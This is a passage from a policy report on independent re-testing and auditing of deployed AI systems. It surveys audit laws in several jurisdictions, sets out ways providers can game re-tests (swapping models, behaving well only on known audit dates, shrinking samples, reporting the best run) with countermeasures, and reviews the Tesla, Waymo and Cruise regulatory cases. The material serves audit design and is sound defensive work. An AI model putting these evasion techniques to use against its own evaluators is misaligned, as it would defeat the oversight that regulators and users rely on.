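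Illinois has gone furthest towards a regular outside check. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires an annual audit of frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The requirement takes effect in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The developer must hire the auditor itself (DLA Piper, 2026), so it chooses and pays the auditor, much as Gujarat's plants did before the experiment.

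The Act bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. That would stop an auditor from owning the developer's shares, but the auditor would still want to be hired again next year. A summary and a redacted version of the report must be published within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General are also informed. Publication should help outsiders notice an auditor who never finds a problem.

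Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit that checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls. This is not a re-test. If a developer's framework allows it to rely on an old test, the auditor can truthfully confirm that it followed the framework even if nobody has tested the model since 2025. The Act's transparency reports don't fill this gap, because the developer owes one only when it deploys a new or substantially modified model.

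Penalties are also low. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest developer covered, and $3 million for later ones. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act. The state could strengthen the audits at moderate cost by having an independent team repeat a randomly chosen part of each auditor's work.

California has focused on who is qualified to assess AI systems. CIO Dive summarises two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The state must certify the verification organisations by January 2028, but the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the framework as voluntary. A provider that expects an old model to fail can therefore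 avoid the test, as some of Gujarat's dirtiest plants apparently did.

A registry of auditors can protect the public if the state removes bad auditors from it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission with procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's registration. The signed law gives that work to the state's Government Operations Agency instead. The state needs evidence of how well an auditor works, and complaints are unlikely to provide it when both the auditor and its client are happy with a pass.

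Testing frontier models can also cost more than an independent assessor can easily afford. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of McNerney's office, reports that METR used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an OpenAI model took part. OpenAI provided the credits for free, and METR used them on a model from the same family as the one in the attack. This does not show that METR's findings were biased, but an assessor that depends on such gifts could lose them after a critical report. A shared fund with compulsory contributions from all large developers would remove that risk.

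The EU has a power closer to Gujarat's system of assigned auditors. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. The provider does not choose the experts. The Act's duties extend to older models from August 2027, so the Office can check those too. But the Office decides when to use this power, and nothing guarantees that it will evaluate a particular model after a threshold changes.

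In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company. An embedded evaluator may learn about failed test runs that an annual auditor would never see. But the pledges are voluntary, and a company that still controls who the evaluators are, what they are paid and what they can access could replace one who reports bad news. Working closely with the company's staff could also affect the evaluators' judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results, however, show that better incentives can make auditors much more honest.

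Australia relies on a public institute. In a speech, the minister Andrew Charlton said that the country's AI Safety Institute was already testing the most powerful models. The institute has its own technical specialists and works with Australia's signals intelligence agency and its national science agency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science*. Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian centre that studies automated decision-making, argue that the institute needs much more funding, greater independence and stronger powers over providers and deployers. A law on evaluations is still a proposal. Parliament appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), and the committee could examine whether such a law should cover models already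 in use.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested released models in July 2026 and published unfavorable results. The institute does not license AI models, so it had no approval of its own to defend, and it did not depend on developers for fees. Its tests show that a public body can re-test models already in use and report unfavorable results. But the institute cannot order a model off the market, so it has to leave the response to the developer or to a regulator with legal authority.

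## How a re-test can be gamed and how to detect it

Even an independent assessor depends on the provider for a good deal. The provider runs the servers, keeps the records of earlier tests and often knows the date of the next one. It can use that control to get a pass for a system that exceeds the threshold, sometimes without reporting a single false number. In the medicines re-test, an assessor might meet five forms of gaming:

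- The provider connects the assessor to a different model from the one hospitals use, perhaps a newer and more expensive one. The pharmacist marks the answers correctly, but they come from the wrong product.
- The provider behaves well only on audit dates. It switches on a slow extra filter for the week of the test and switches it off afterwards to save money.
- The provider chooses a definition of the error rate that suits it. Suppose 3,000 patients ask five questions each, and six of them receive one dangerous answer. The rate is 0.04% per answer, which is within the 0.1% limit, but 0.2% per patient, which is twice the limit.
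- The provider shrinks the sample, for example by leaving out conversations with incomplete records, until too few remain to reveal a high error rate.
- The provider runs the test several times and reports only the best result.

Honest providers can produce some of the same patterns as those gaming the test. A routine update may fall in the week of the test, and hospitals sometimes lose records. An odd result is therefore a reason to investigate, and the most useful checks work whether or not the provider meant to mislead anyone.

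### Reporting the best of several tests

As calculated earlier, a system with an error rate of 0.5% has about a 22% chance of passing a clean test of 300 questions. If the provider runs the test five times with fresh questions, the chance that the system fails every time is 0.78^5, or about 29%. The chance of at least one pass is therefore

1 − 0.78^5 = 0.71.

Five attempts raise the chance of a false clearance from 22% to about 71%, and twelve raise it to about 95%. The provider may not have to finish the failed runs, because it can stop each one at the first dangerous answer and blame a technical fault, much as New York's garages could abort a car test without reporting it. It can also hire several auditors and send the regulator only a passing report.

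Together, the five runs would normally produce seven or eight dangerous answers in 1,500, and the chance that all 1,500 would be safe is about 0.05%. If assessors must register each run with the regulator before it starts, and the regulator pools the results, the provider gains little or nothing by repeating the test. The provider can still practise on other questions beforehand, which does no harm and may help it find faults.

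If the regulator wants to allow separate attempts, it can make each test longer. A system exactly at the 0.1% limit has a 5% chance of answering 3,000 questions without an error, but with five attempts its chance of doing so at least once is about 23%. Increasing each test to about 4,600 questions brings the overall chance back to 5%. The system with the 0.5% error rate would have almost no chance of passing at either length, even with five attempts.

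### Shrinking the sample

Using only synthetic data, Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a provider that reports on its own performance and an auditor that checks some of the reports. In each of 12 rounds, the provider reports a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score looks better. The rounds represent six years of half-yearly reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms.

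When the auditor checks a round, it compares the reported score with the true one. It flags the report if the difference is larger than

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the reported score and *n* is the number of cases behind it. This margin allows for chance, and an honest report would exceed it about 5% of the time. The margin grows as the sample shrinks. The table shows what happens to a provider that overstates its score by 0.05 when *p* is 0.5.

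| Cases in the sample | Margin | Misstatement of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.031 | Caught |
| 500 | 0.044 | Caught |
| 100 | 0.098 | Missed |

One simulated provider exploited the wider margin allowed for smaller samples. Whenever its true score fell below 0.40, it cut the sample from 1,000 cases to 100 and added 0.05 to the score it reported. Audits on fixed dates never caught it in the 12 rounds. Another policy, which added audits after a suspicious gap, checked eight rounds but also failed because the gap was still within the wider margin. A rule that flagged any report based on fewer than 500 cases exposed the provider at the first audit.

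A minimum sample also flags an honest provider that has only 100 cases, such as one whose system advises on a rare disease. The regulator could let such a provider combine cases from several periods. For a large provider, the assessor should also ask about any cases missing from its report. If the report covers 100 patients out of 1,000, the other 900 may be the ones the system serves worst.

The formula is unreliable when failures are very rare. With 3,000 answers and a reported rate of 0.1%, it gives a margin of about 0.11 percentage points, so a provider could report 0.1% for a system with a true rate of 0.2% without being flagged. If the provider reports no failures, the margin falls to zero, even though the sample still leaves uncertainty. An assessor of the medicines system should instead use the upper bounds described earlier.

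### Behaving well only on audit dates

The simulation also tested how much a provider gains from knowing the audit dates. One provider overstated its score by 0.05 in unaudited rounds and reported honestly in audited ones. When it knew the dates, it went undetected under all five of the auditor's policies. Choosing the dates at random did not help as long as the provider could see them in advance. Adding audits after a suspicious gap did not help either, because the auditor never saw such a gap.

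| Provider's behaviour | Auditor's policy | Average rounds before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Overstates by 0.05 in every round | Every third round | 2.0 |
| Overstates by 0.05 only in unaudited rounds | Any of the five, with known dates | Never detected |
| Overstates by 0.05 in every round | Four random rounds, kept private | 1.3 |
| Guesses the audit dates and is honest only on those | Four random rounds, kept private | 2.1 |
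| Makes five estimates and reports the highest | Every third round | 2.7 |
| Cuts the sample to 100 and overstates by 0.05 | Every third round | Never detected |
| Same | Every third round, with a minimum of 500 cases | 2.0 |

With a private schedule, the auditor caught both the provider that ignored the dates and the one that guessed them in all 30 runs of the simulation. But a provider that cheats only occasionally can still escape detection. If the auditor secretly checks four rounds out of 12, a provider that misreports in one round has a two in three chance of escaping. That chance falls to about a quarter if it misreports in three rounds and to 3% if it misreports in six. Secret dates therefore work best against long-running cheating, which also saves the most money.

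Frequent audits also create a risk of false accusations. If each audit has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an honest provider has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in four audits. Burnat and Davidson tested a standard correction that widens the margin according to the number of audits. It kept the overall false-alarm rate to 6.5% or less, but the auditor took 4.2 rounds instead of 2.7 to catch a provider that reported the highest of five estimates.

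The simulation is useful for finding weaknesses in an audit plan, such as the one in the table's second row, which any plan with published dates has whether or not a provider exploits it. The figures do not show how often real companies cheat or how quickly a regulator would catch them. Burnat and Davidson chose an overstatement of 0.05 because it lies between the two margins, where sample size decides the outcome. Their simulated auditor knows the true score exactly, which no real assessor does, and their simulated providers follow fixed plans without weighing profits against penalties.

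This form of gaming is easier for AI providers than it was for the factories in Gujarat. A factory needs time to clean up, but a provider can change a filter in seconds and could do so only for the assessor's account. Keeping the test date secret therefore helps little if the assessor always logs in under its own name. The assessor could instead send questions through ordinary hospital accounts, with the hospitals' agreement, and mix them with the normal traffic.

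### Choosing a convenient definition

An online platform can improve its safety score without reducing harm. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) considers a platform that recommends posts to users. A classifier gives each post a harm score from 0 to 1, and the platform passes if the average score of its recommendations stays within a limit. The classifier may score two versions of the same harmful post very differently because of their wording or captions, so the platform can pass by recommending the version with the lower score.

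In a hypothetical catalogue, three harmful posts score between 0.85 and 0.95 before rewording and between 0.10 and 0.15 after. If the limit is 0.10, a platform that wants to maximize engagement can recommend only harmful posts and still pass.

Burnat and Davidson propose giving every version of a post the highest score that any version receives, so that rewording brings no advantage. The same platform would then recommend no harmful posts with a limit of 0.10. With a limit of 0.20, harmful posts would make up about 7% of its recommendations.

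The rule also gives a ceiling on harm that does not depend on what the platform wants. Every harmful post in the catalogue now scores at least 0.85. If *h* is the harmful share of recommendations and *M* is the average score, the harmful posts alone contribute at least 0.85*h* to *M*, so

*h* ≤ *M*/0.85.

With *M* at 0.20, the harmful share cannot exceed about 24%.

The ceiling holds only if the auditor has grouped and labelled the posts correctly. If the auditor labels one harmful post as harmless, the platform can recommend that post to everyone, so high average labelling accuracy is not enough. The method also fails where the classifier misses a kind of harm in every version. If the highest score in a harmful group is 0.05, a limit of 0.20 allows a harmful share of up to "400%", so the limit has no effect. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting such groups separately as uncertified. They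 tested the method only on synthetic catalogues, and a real platform could invent versions that the auditor had not considered.

An assessor of the medicines system could ask each question in several wordings and count it as failed if any wording produced a dangerous answer. This would stop the provider from arguing for the wordings its system handles best. But the measured failure rate would be higher than the error rate among ordinary patients, so the regulator would need a separate limit for it. The pass rule should also specify whether the rate is per answer or per patient, and the assessor can calculate it from the raw answers without relying on the provider's summary.

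### Changing the system after a test

A provider may answer every test question honestly and change the system the next day. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a provider could change a system after a single audit. In their model, the auditor measures fairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, and records the system's decisions about a limited number of people. The provider can then switch to any system that makes the same decisions about those people.

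However well the auditor chooses its sample, the company can increase that difference by at least

(*N* − *B*)/*s*,

where *B* is the number of people in the audit and *s* is the size of the larger group. *N* is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap. They are the members of the favoured group whom the system rejects and the members of the other group whom it accepts.

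Suppose the hiring tool handles 1,000 younger and 1,000 older applicants, and shortlists 400 of the younger and 350 of the older, a gap of five percentage points. The company could widen the gap by shortlisting the 600 rejected younger applicants and rejecting the 350 shortlisted older ones, so *N* is 950. If the auditor checks 200 people, chosen as well as possible, the company can still add (950 − 200)/1,000, or 75 percentage points, to the gap. The auditor could rule out any increase only by checking all 950.

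A more representative sample gives even less protection. If the auditor must take 100 people from each group, and the gap in the sample must be within five points of the true gap, the company can add at least 84 points. A representative sample includes people whose decisions the company had no reason to reverse, and checking them uses up part of the budget.

Few companies could use all this freedom. A retailer would notice if its hiring tool started shortlisting almost every younger applicant and almost no older ones. The calculation also assumes that the company can build a system with any pattern of decisions. When Verma and colleagues tried ordinary statistical models and small neural networks on real datasets, the increases were much smaller. In a dataset on reoffending, they were very small once the auditor had checked more than about 50 people. Large AI systems may be closer to the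 worst case, since a provider can store fixed answers to known questions and change everything else.

The analysis covers only a single audit, and Verma and colleagues suggest repeated audits and monitoring to narrow the gap. A regulator could also have the assessor record a cryptographic hash of the model and its settings. This is a short code calculated from the files, and it changes if anyone alters them. An inspector could later recalculate it on the provider's servers with almost no effort. The hash would show whether the stored files had changed, but not whether the provider was using them to answer the hospitals' questions.

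### Hiding which questions count

A provider that recognises the test questions can also change its answers to those questions only. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked Japanese regulators' searches for scam advertisements and deleted what those searches would find.

A provider may need to falsify very few answers to pass a re-test. Suppose an auditor tests a lending system on 400 people, 200 from each of two groups, and the gap in approval rates is one percentage point above the limit. One percent of 200 is two people, so the provider can pass by falsifying two decisions.

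Godinot and colleagues propose an audit in which the provider cannot tell which answers the auditor will use:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of cases, for example 2,000.
2. The provider records a decision on each case and sends the auditor a cryptographic commitment, which lets the auditor detect any later change.
3. The auditor collects 400 of the decisions through private information retrieval, a technique for fetching entries from a database without revealing which ones.
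4. The auditor includes some "canaries", cases for which it already knows the system's normal decision, perhaps from using the service as an ordinary customer. A different answer to a canary exposes the manipulation.

If the provider falsifies *m* of *n* answers and the auditor has *k* canaries, the chance of detection is

1 − (1 − *q* × *m*/*n*)^*k*,

where *q* is the chance that the provider cannot recognise a canary. With two false answers in 400, 50 canaries and a *q* of 0.8, the chance is only about 18%. Hiding the sample should improve it, because the provider has to falsify answers throughout the larger set and has to overcorrect in case the auditor draws an unlucky sample.

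The table gives the calculated chance of detection for three datasets, again with 50 canaries. In each, the provider wants to hide half the gap between two groups.

| Dataset and groups compared | Provider knows the sample | Sample hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-card customers, by gender | 20% | 36% |
| Reoffending predictions, by race | 68% | 90% |
| Hate-speech detection, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

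The hate-speech results are poor because the smaller group makes up only 8% of cases and the gap is tiny, so the provider needs few false answers.

The improvement also depends on the provider being cautious. In the credit-card example, the provider that knew the sample falsified 38 of 6,750 answers (0.6%), just enough to pass. The provider that didn't know the sample falsified 152 of 13,500 (1.1%), roughly enough to remove the entire gap. A provider willing to accept about an even chance of failing could aim exactly for the limit. It would falsify about 0.6% of the larger set, and the canaries would be no more likely to expose it than before. Hiding the sample would still help, because such a provider could no longer be sure of passing.

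Retrieving an answer cryptographically from a one-gigabyte database takes about a tenth of a second, after some preparation. The provider's extra work is mainly answering more questions, and the auditor examines no more answers than before. For the medicines system, the provider might answer 15,000 questions while the pharmacists mark only a secret 3,000 of them.

The provider still knows the full set and could use a better model to answer all of it. Canaries are meant to catch this, but they work less well for a system that writes text. The medicines system may word the same advice differently each time, so a difference between two answers is weak evidence that they came from different models. The assessor would have to compare how often the live service and the test version give dangerous answers. At rates near 0.1%, that takes thousands of questions rather than 50.

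### Checking which model answers

Many providers offer their models through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send requests and receive answers. Customers can't see which model produced an answer. Researchers have developed tests to detect when one model has been substituted for another, mostly to catch sellers that charge for one model and answer some requests with a cheaper one. An assessor could use the same tests to check that hospitals receive the model that passed the re-test.

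*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for an auditor who has a copy of the claimed model's weights. The auditor sends the service 200 prompts and uses the copy to calculate how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. Honest providers choose different settings, which can make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the test first corrects for this overall shift. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations above the model's typical level of surprise. If there are more of these than honest settings can explain, another model probably wrote some of the answers.

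The company tried this on 26 honest services offering two openly available models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. False alarms occurred in at most 6.9% of simulated audits of any one service. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes of computing on one graphics processor.

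Older methods did worse in the same comparison. One came from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which tested for complete replacement of a model as well as for compressed and fine-tuned versions. An adapted form of that method never detected a 10% substitution after the company set the method's threshold to tolerate legitimate differences in settings.

The new test also failed seriously when the substitute was the previous version of Qwen, as served on the developer's own platform. With normal user settings, it never detected the substitution when the old version answered 10% of 400 requests. When the old version answered a quarter of 200 requests, the test detected it only 7% of the time. A provider gaming a re-test would probably swap one version of its own model for another, and the two are likely to be hard to tell apart in the same way.

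Some substitute models are easier to recognise by their actions than by their text. *AgentProv* (2026) identifies a model by how often it chooses each of its available tools in a set of test situations. It detected the substitution in all 630 model pairs tested. According to the paper, text-based tests can wrongly flag honest providers. An assessor of the medicines system might record when the system looks up a dose and when it answers from memory, but this method cannot be used on a system without tools.

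A provider may also keep the same model and secretly train it further. Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, give the example of a service that charges by the length of its answers and trains its model to write longer ones. Their auditor starts with the original model, guesses the provider's motive and trains its own version of the altered model. For each answer *y* from the service, it calculates

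log(*P*(*y* | altered model)/*P*(*y* | original model))

and adds the result to a running total. If the total exceeds log(1/0.05), or about 3, the auditor concludes that the provider has altered the model. The rule is designed to keep the risk of a false accusation to about 5%, however long the auditor continues.

Detecting the change took an average of 1.08 answers on the larger of two small models, with no false accusations in 100 trials. On the smaller model, it took between four and seven answers, with false accusations in 1% to 6% of trials. Subtler changes take more answers to detect. If each answer adds 0.3 to the total on average, the auditor needs about ten answers, and if each adds 0.003, it needs about 1,000. The experiment used a single prompt, "Once upon a time", and a known motive. An assessor who did not know why a provider had altered its model would find it harder to choose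 what to test for.

Both *API-TAIL* and the method of Harris and colleagues require the original model's weights, which commercial developers rarely publish. For a closed model, the regulator would have to require the provider to deposit a copy of the weights or run the calculation under supervision. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outsiders typically see only a fixed user interface, and that methods based on output alone are often weak against realistic substitution.

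Even if the model matches, the rest of the system may not. *API-TAIL* is designed to tolerate differences in system prompts, because honest sellers use different ones, so the assessor has to check the prompt, filters and tools separately.

### A checklist for the assessor

Registering test runs and fixing definitions cost so little that a regulator could require both in every re-test. Secret tests cost more because pharmacists have to mark the answers. The marking costs below assume five minutes per answer at €80 an hour, as in the earlier example.

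| Form of gaming | Countermeasure | Approximate cost for the medicines system |
|---|---|---|
| A different model for the assessor | Record a hash of the tested version, then run a substitution test on answers from hospital accounts | Under €1 in API charges if prices are similar to those in the *API-TAIL* trial, plus secure access to the weights |
| Good behaviour only on audit dates | Test on secret dates through ordinary hospital accounts | €20,000 for each 3,000 answers, or €80,000 for four tests a year |
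| A convenient definition | Fix the definition in advance and calculate the rate from raw answers | A few days of staff time; asking every question in three wordings would raise the marking cost from €20,000 to €60,000 |
| A shrunken sample | Set a minimum sample and require a reason for every excluded case | €20,000 for 3,000 answers, compared with €2,000 for 300; small providers may need an exception |
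| Only the best of several tests reported | Register every run before it starts and pool the results | Little beyond keeping the register; allowing five separate attempts instead would cost about €31,000 for each test of 4,600 answers |

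## Evidence on the conduct of AI developers and deployers

Simulations show how a provider could game a re-test, but some of the most detailed public evidence of what companies actually do comes from automated driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, can investigate vehicles already on the road. If there is a safety defect, the manufacturer recalls the vehicles and fixes them, often with a software update sent over the internet. NHTSA can then open a "recall query" to check whether the fix worked.

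A recall query resembles a re-test because the regulator examines a product in use after asking for it to be made safer. The main difference is that no numerical limit has changed. NHTSA's queries about Tesla and Waymo are therefore fairly similar to the medicines re-test. The criminal case against Cruise is less similar because it concerned a crash report rather than a test, but it is the only one of the three in which a company admitted dishonesty.

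### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers automatically and adjusts cruising speed to traffic, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. NHTSA investigated crashes in which drivers had apparently relied on it too much. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume*, which ended the investigation, concludes that Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient in certain circumstances.

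NHTSA raised its concerns with Tesla in October 2023, and on 12 December Tesla recalled about 2.03 million vehicles for a five-part fix. Electrek (2024) reports that Tesla disagreed with the regulator's findings but agreed to add more warnings. NHTSA describes less disagreement, because Tesla's recall filing accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

| Problem | Tesla's change |
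|---|---|
| The driver cancels the steering by accident and does not notice | An optional setting that starts Autopilot with a single pull and switches off cruise control together with the steering |
| Drivers use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls |
| The driver stops paying attention just after switching Autopilot on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
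| The driver stops paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns of Autopilot |
| Warnings are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only |

On 25 April 2024, four and a half months after the recall, NHTSA opened a query into whether these changes were adequate. It already knew of 20 crashes in cars that had received the fix. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, divides them into the same three types that the original investigation identified. In nine, the car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. Six involved a loss of control on a slippery road. In the other five, the driver had accidentally cancelled the automatic steering while cruise control stayed on.

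The single-pull setting is meant to prevent accidents like those five, but Tesla left it off in cars it had already sold. Owners had to find it in a menu and turn it on, and they could turn it off again, even while driving. The letter does not state whether the setting was on in the cars that crashed. NHTSA asked Tesla how many cars were using the setting each week.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled vehicles, or 98.8%, as remedied by January 2026. This rate is less reassuring than it looks, because a car can count as remedied even if its owner hasn't turned on the single-pull setting, which is part of the fix. If only one owner in ten had turned it on, that part of the fix would be active in about 10% of the cars.

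NHTSA also ran its own preliminary test on some cars. In the one condition tested, with the cabin camera covered, its engineers could not find any difference between the old and new software in when driver warnings began. Fortune (2024) reported more broadly that investigators had found no difference between the warnings before and after the recall. The letter does not make that broader claim, and the test does not show whether warnings improved in cars whose cameras could see the driver.

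Fortune also quoted Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies the safety of automated driving, as saying that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy". He regarded the recall as an attempt to pacify NHTSA. The optional setting is consistent with that criticism, but Tesla's motive is harder to establish, because it could also have made the setting optional after honestly misjudging how many owners would use it.

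Remote updates would also complicate any re-test. After releasing the fix, Tesla changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring, so a test of the first version might not describe the cars on the road a few months later. Tesla also released separate updates, outside the recall, to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes, two problems NHTSA had pointed out before the recall. If crashes fell afterwards, it would be difficult to know how much of the improvement came from the recall. NHTSA asked Tesla to explain why the recall didn't include these updates, though they may simply not have been ready in December.

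### What 20 crashes can show

Twenty crashes alone do not show that the fix failed, because the count depends on how far people drove. Suppose Autopilot had 100 crashes in a billion miles before the recall, a rate of 0.1 per million miles. If cars with the fix then drove 400 million miles on Autopilot, 20 crashes would be 0.05 per million, half the old rate. If they drove only 100 million miles, the rate would have doubled to 0.2.

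NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven on Autopilot before the recall and for the miles driven after it, split by whether the car had the fix. Even with those figures, 20 crashes would give only a rough estimate of the crash rate, because chance could produce that number if the expected total were anywhere between about 12 and 31. Most of the period between the recall and the query was also winter, so NHTSA would have to compare the six crashes on slippery roads with those in earlier winters rather than in whole years.

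In the letter, NHTSA also asks whether Tesla had calculated in advance how many crashes each change would prevent, and whether it had tested the changes on human participants. A prediction made before release would let NHTSA check whether a change worked as well as Tesla expected. If Tesla had expected the single-pull setting to prevent 60% of accidental cancellations, for example, NHTSA could compare that figure with the actual reduction. Without a prediction, Tesla could present almost any decrease as a success.

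Another weakness in the data is that NHTSA learned of most of the 20 crashes through its standing order requiring companies to report crashes. The regulator was therefore judging the fix largely on reports from the industry it regulates, and Cruise has admitted falsifying a crash report.

It is unclear whether NHTSA has since reached a conclusion about the fix. The public evidence suggests that parts of the fix were weak, but does not show that Tesla falsified or concealed test results.

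### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo operates driverless taxis and owns the cars, so it is both provider and deployer. In 2025 some of its cars slowed or stopped for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo updated its software and stated in the recall notice it filed on 10 December that every affected car had received the new version (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

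There was already evidence that the problem continued. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* describes videos from the school district in Austin, Texas, showing at least 19 violations since the start of the school year. In a letter dated 20 November, the district reported five that month after Waymo said it had updated its software. Wayne Sneed, the district's police chief, then described another video, from 1 December, of a Waymo car passing a bus while students were boarding, although the bus's lights had been flashing for almost a minute. He said the district had shown Waymo the video and repeatedly asked it to stop operating until it had solved the problem, but the company had refused.

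| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 17 November 2025 | Waymo finishes updating its cars |
| 1 December 2025 | A Waymo car passes a school bus while students are boarding |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files the recall |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Two more school-bus incidents occur in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked |

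The January incidents are part of a separate investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which looks for the causes of accidents and recommends ways to prevent them. When NHTSA opened its query in November 2026, it noted that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update.

Waymo told Fox Business in December 2025 that the update had "meaningfully improved performance" to a level better than human drivers. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

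Both of Waymo's answers could be true even if the original fix was inadequate. A car can perform better than human drivers and still break the law by sometimes failing to stop for a school bus. The lack of citations since March may reflect later updates. It is also an incomplete measure, because police can issue a citation only if somebody notices and reports the violation, and schools were closed for part of that time. The number of buses the cars met would be more informative. If the cars passed none illegally, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.03% after 10,000 buses and 1% after 300, by the same calculation as in the medicines test.

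NHTSA's comparison has a similar limitation, because the period after the update was much longer than the period before it. If there were 25 violations in the three months of school before the update and 30 in the nine months after it, most would have happened after the update, even though the monthly rate would have fallen from about eight to about three.

The public documents do not show how Waymo came to release an inadequate fix, if it did. It may have released the new software without a realistic test, or tested it and missed the remaining failures. More seriously, it may have known the defect remained when it filed the recall. The December video is a reason to investigate that last possibility, but engineers who had seen a large improvement might have taken one violation for a rare exception. Waymo's statement that all the cars had the new software could also be accurate even if the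 software did not work.

The school district could challenge Waymo's account because it had its own videos. In the medicines case, hospitals could challenge the provider's account if they kept copies of the system's answers and had a pharmacist review a sample after each update. They would then not have to rely on the provider alone for evidence that a fix had worked. Waymo's conduct is weaker evidence about deployers that buy their systems from another company, because Waymo knew how to change its software and had the power to do so.

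### Cruise's false crash report

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi ran over her and stopped, but its sensors did not detect that she was underneath. It then started to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet.

*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes what the company told NHTSA about a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. On a video call the next morning, Cruise employees described the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical difficulties kept the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging. It gave NHTSA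 the full video the same day, but did not correct the omission then or in a later report ten days after the crash.

Cruise admitted providing a false record intended to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. Under an agreement with prosecutors in November 2024, it paid a $500,000 criminal fine and had to set up a safety compliance programme, cooperate with investigators and report annually on its progress. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement within three years. NHTSA had already fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete reports, according to the news article *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*.

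The Cruise case is strong evidence that a company operating an AI system in public misled its safety regulator, and Cruise admitted that it did so intentionally. But the company did not falsify a re-test, and one case cannot show how often AI companies mislead regulators. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for carrying out an internal investigation and publishing the findings, giving the government documents it could have withheld, and no longer employing the people it had identified as responsible.

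Cruise's report was false because it left out the dragging of the pedestrian, and the wording of the reporting rule helped prosecutors treat that omission as a crime. NHTSA required a description of events before, during and after the crash, so the report was clearly incomplete. A rule for re-tests needs to be just as specific. If the medicines regulator asks only for "the test result", a provider that ran several tests and reported only the best result could argue that it had answered truthfully.

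The case also shows why raw evidence is useful. Volkswagen used software to cheat emissions tests, whereas Cruise gave NHTSA a video that contradicted its written account. Similarly, an assessor who had the medicines system's original answers could find dangerous ones that the provider's summary left out, but only if someone compared the answers with the summary.

Cruise's behaviour does not fit well with the earlier calculation of when a company gains from falsifying a report. The company omitted the dragging from its report but handed over the video that proved it on the same day, which a company carefully planning to deceive NHTSA would probably not have done. Employees under pressure after a serious accident may not think far ahead. Higher fines might have little effect on such decisions, and requiring someone outside the operating team to check each report against the video might do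 more.

Cruise's fines totaled $2 million. Fines of that size would not, on their own, deter a company that weighs penalties against gains from falsifying a valuable re-test. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the expected fine would be $400,000, far less than the €40 million that the medicines provider could keep by passing. Cruise also faced other consequences, including the loss of staff and the risk of prosecution.

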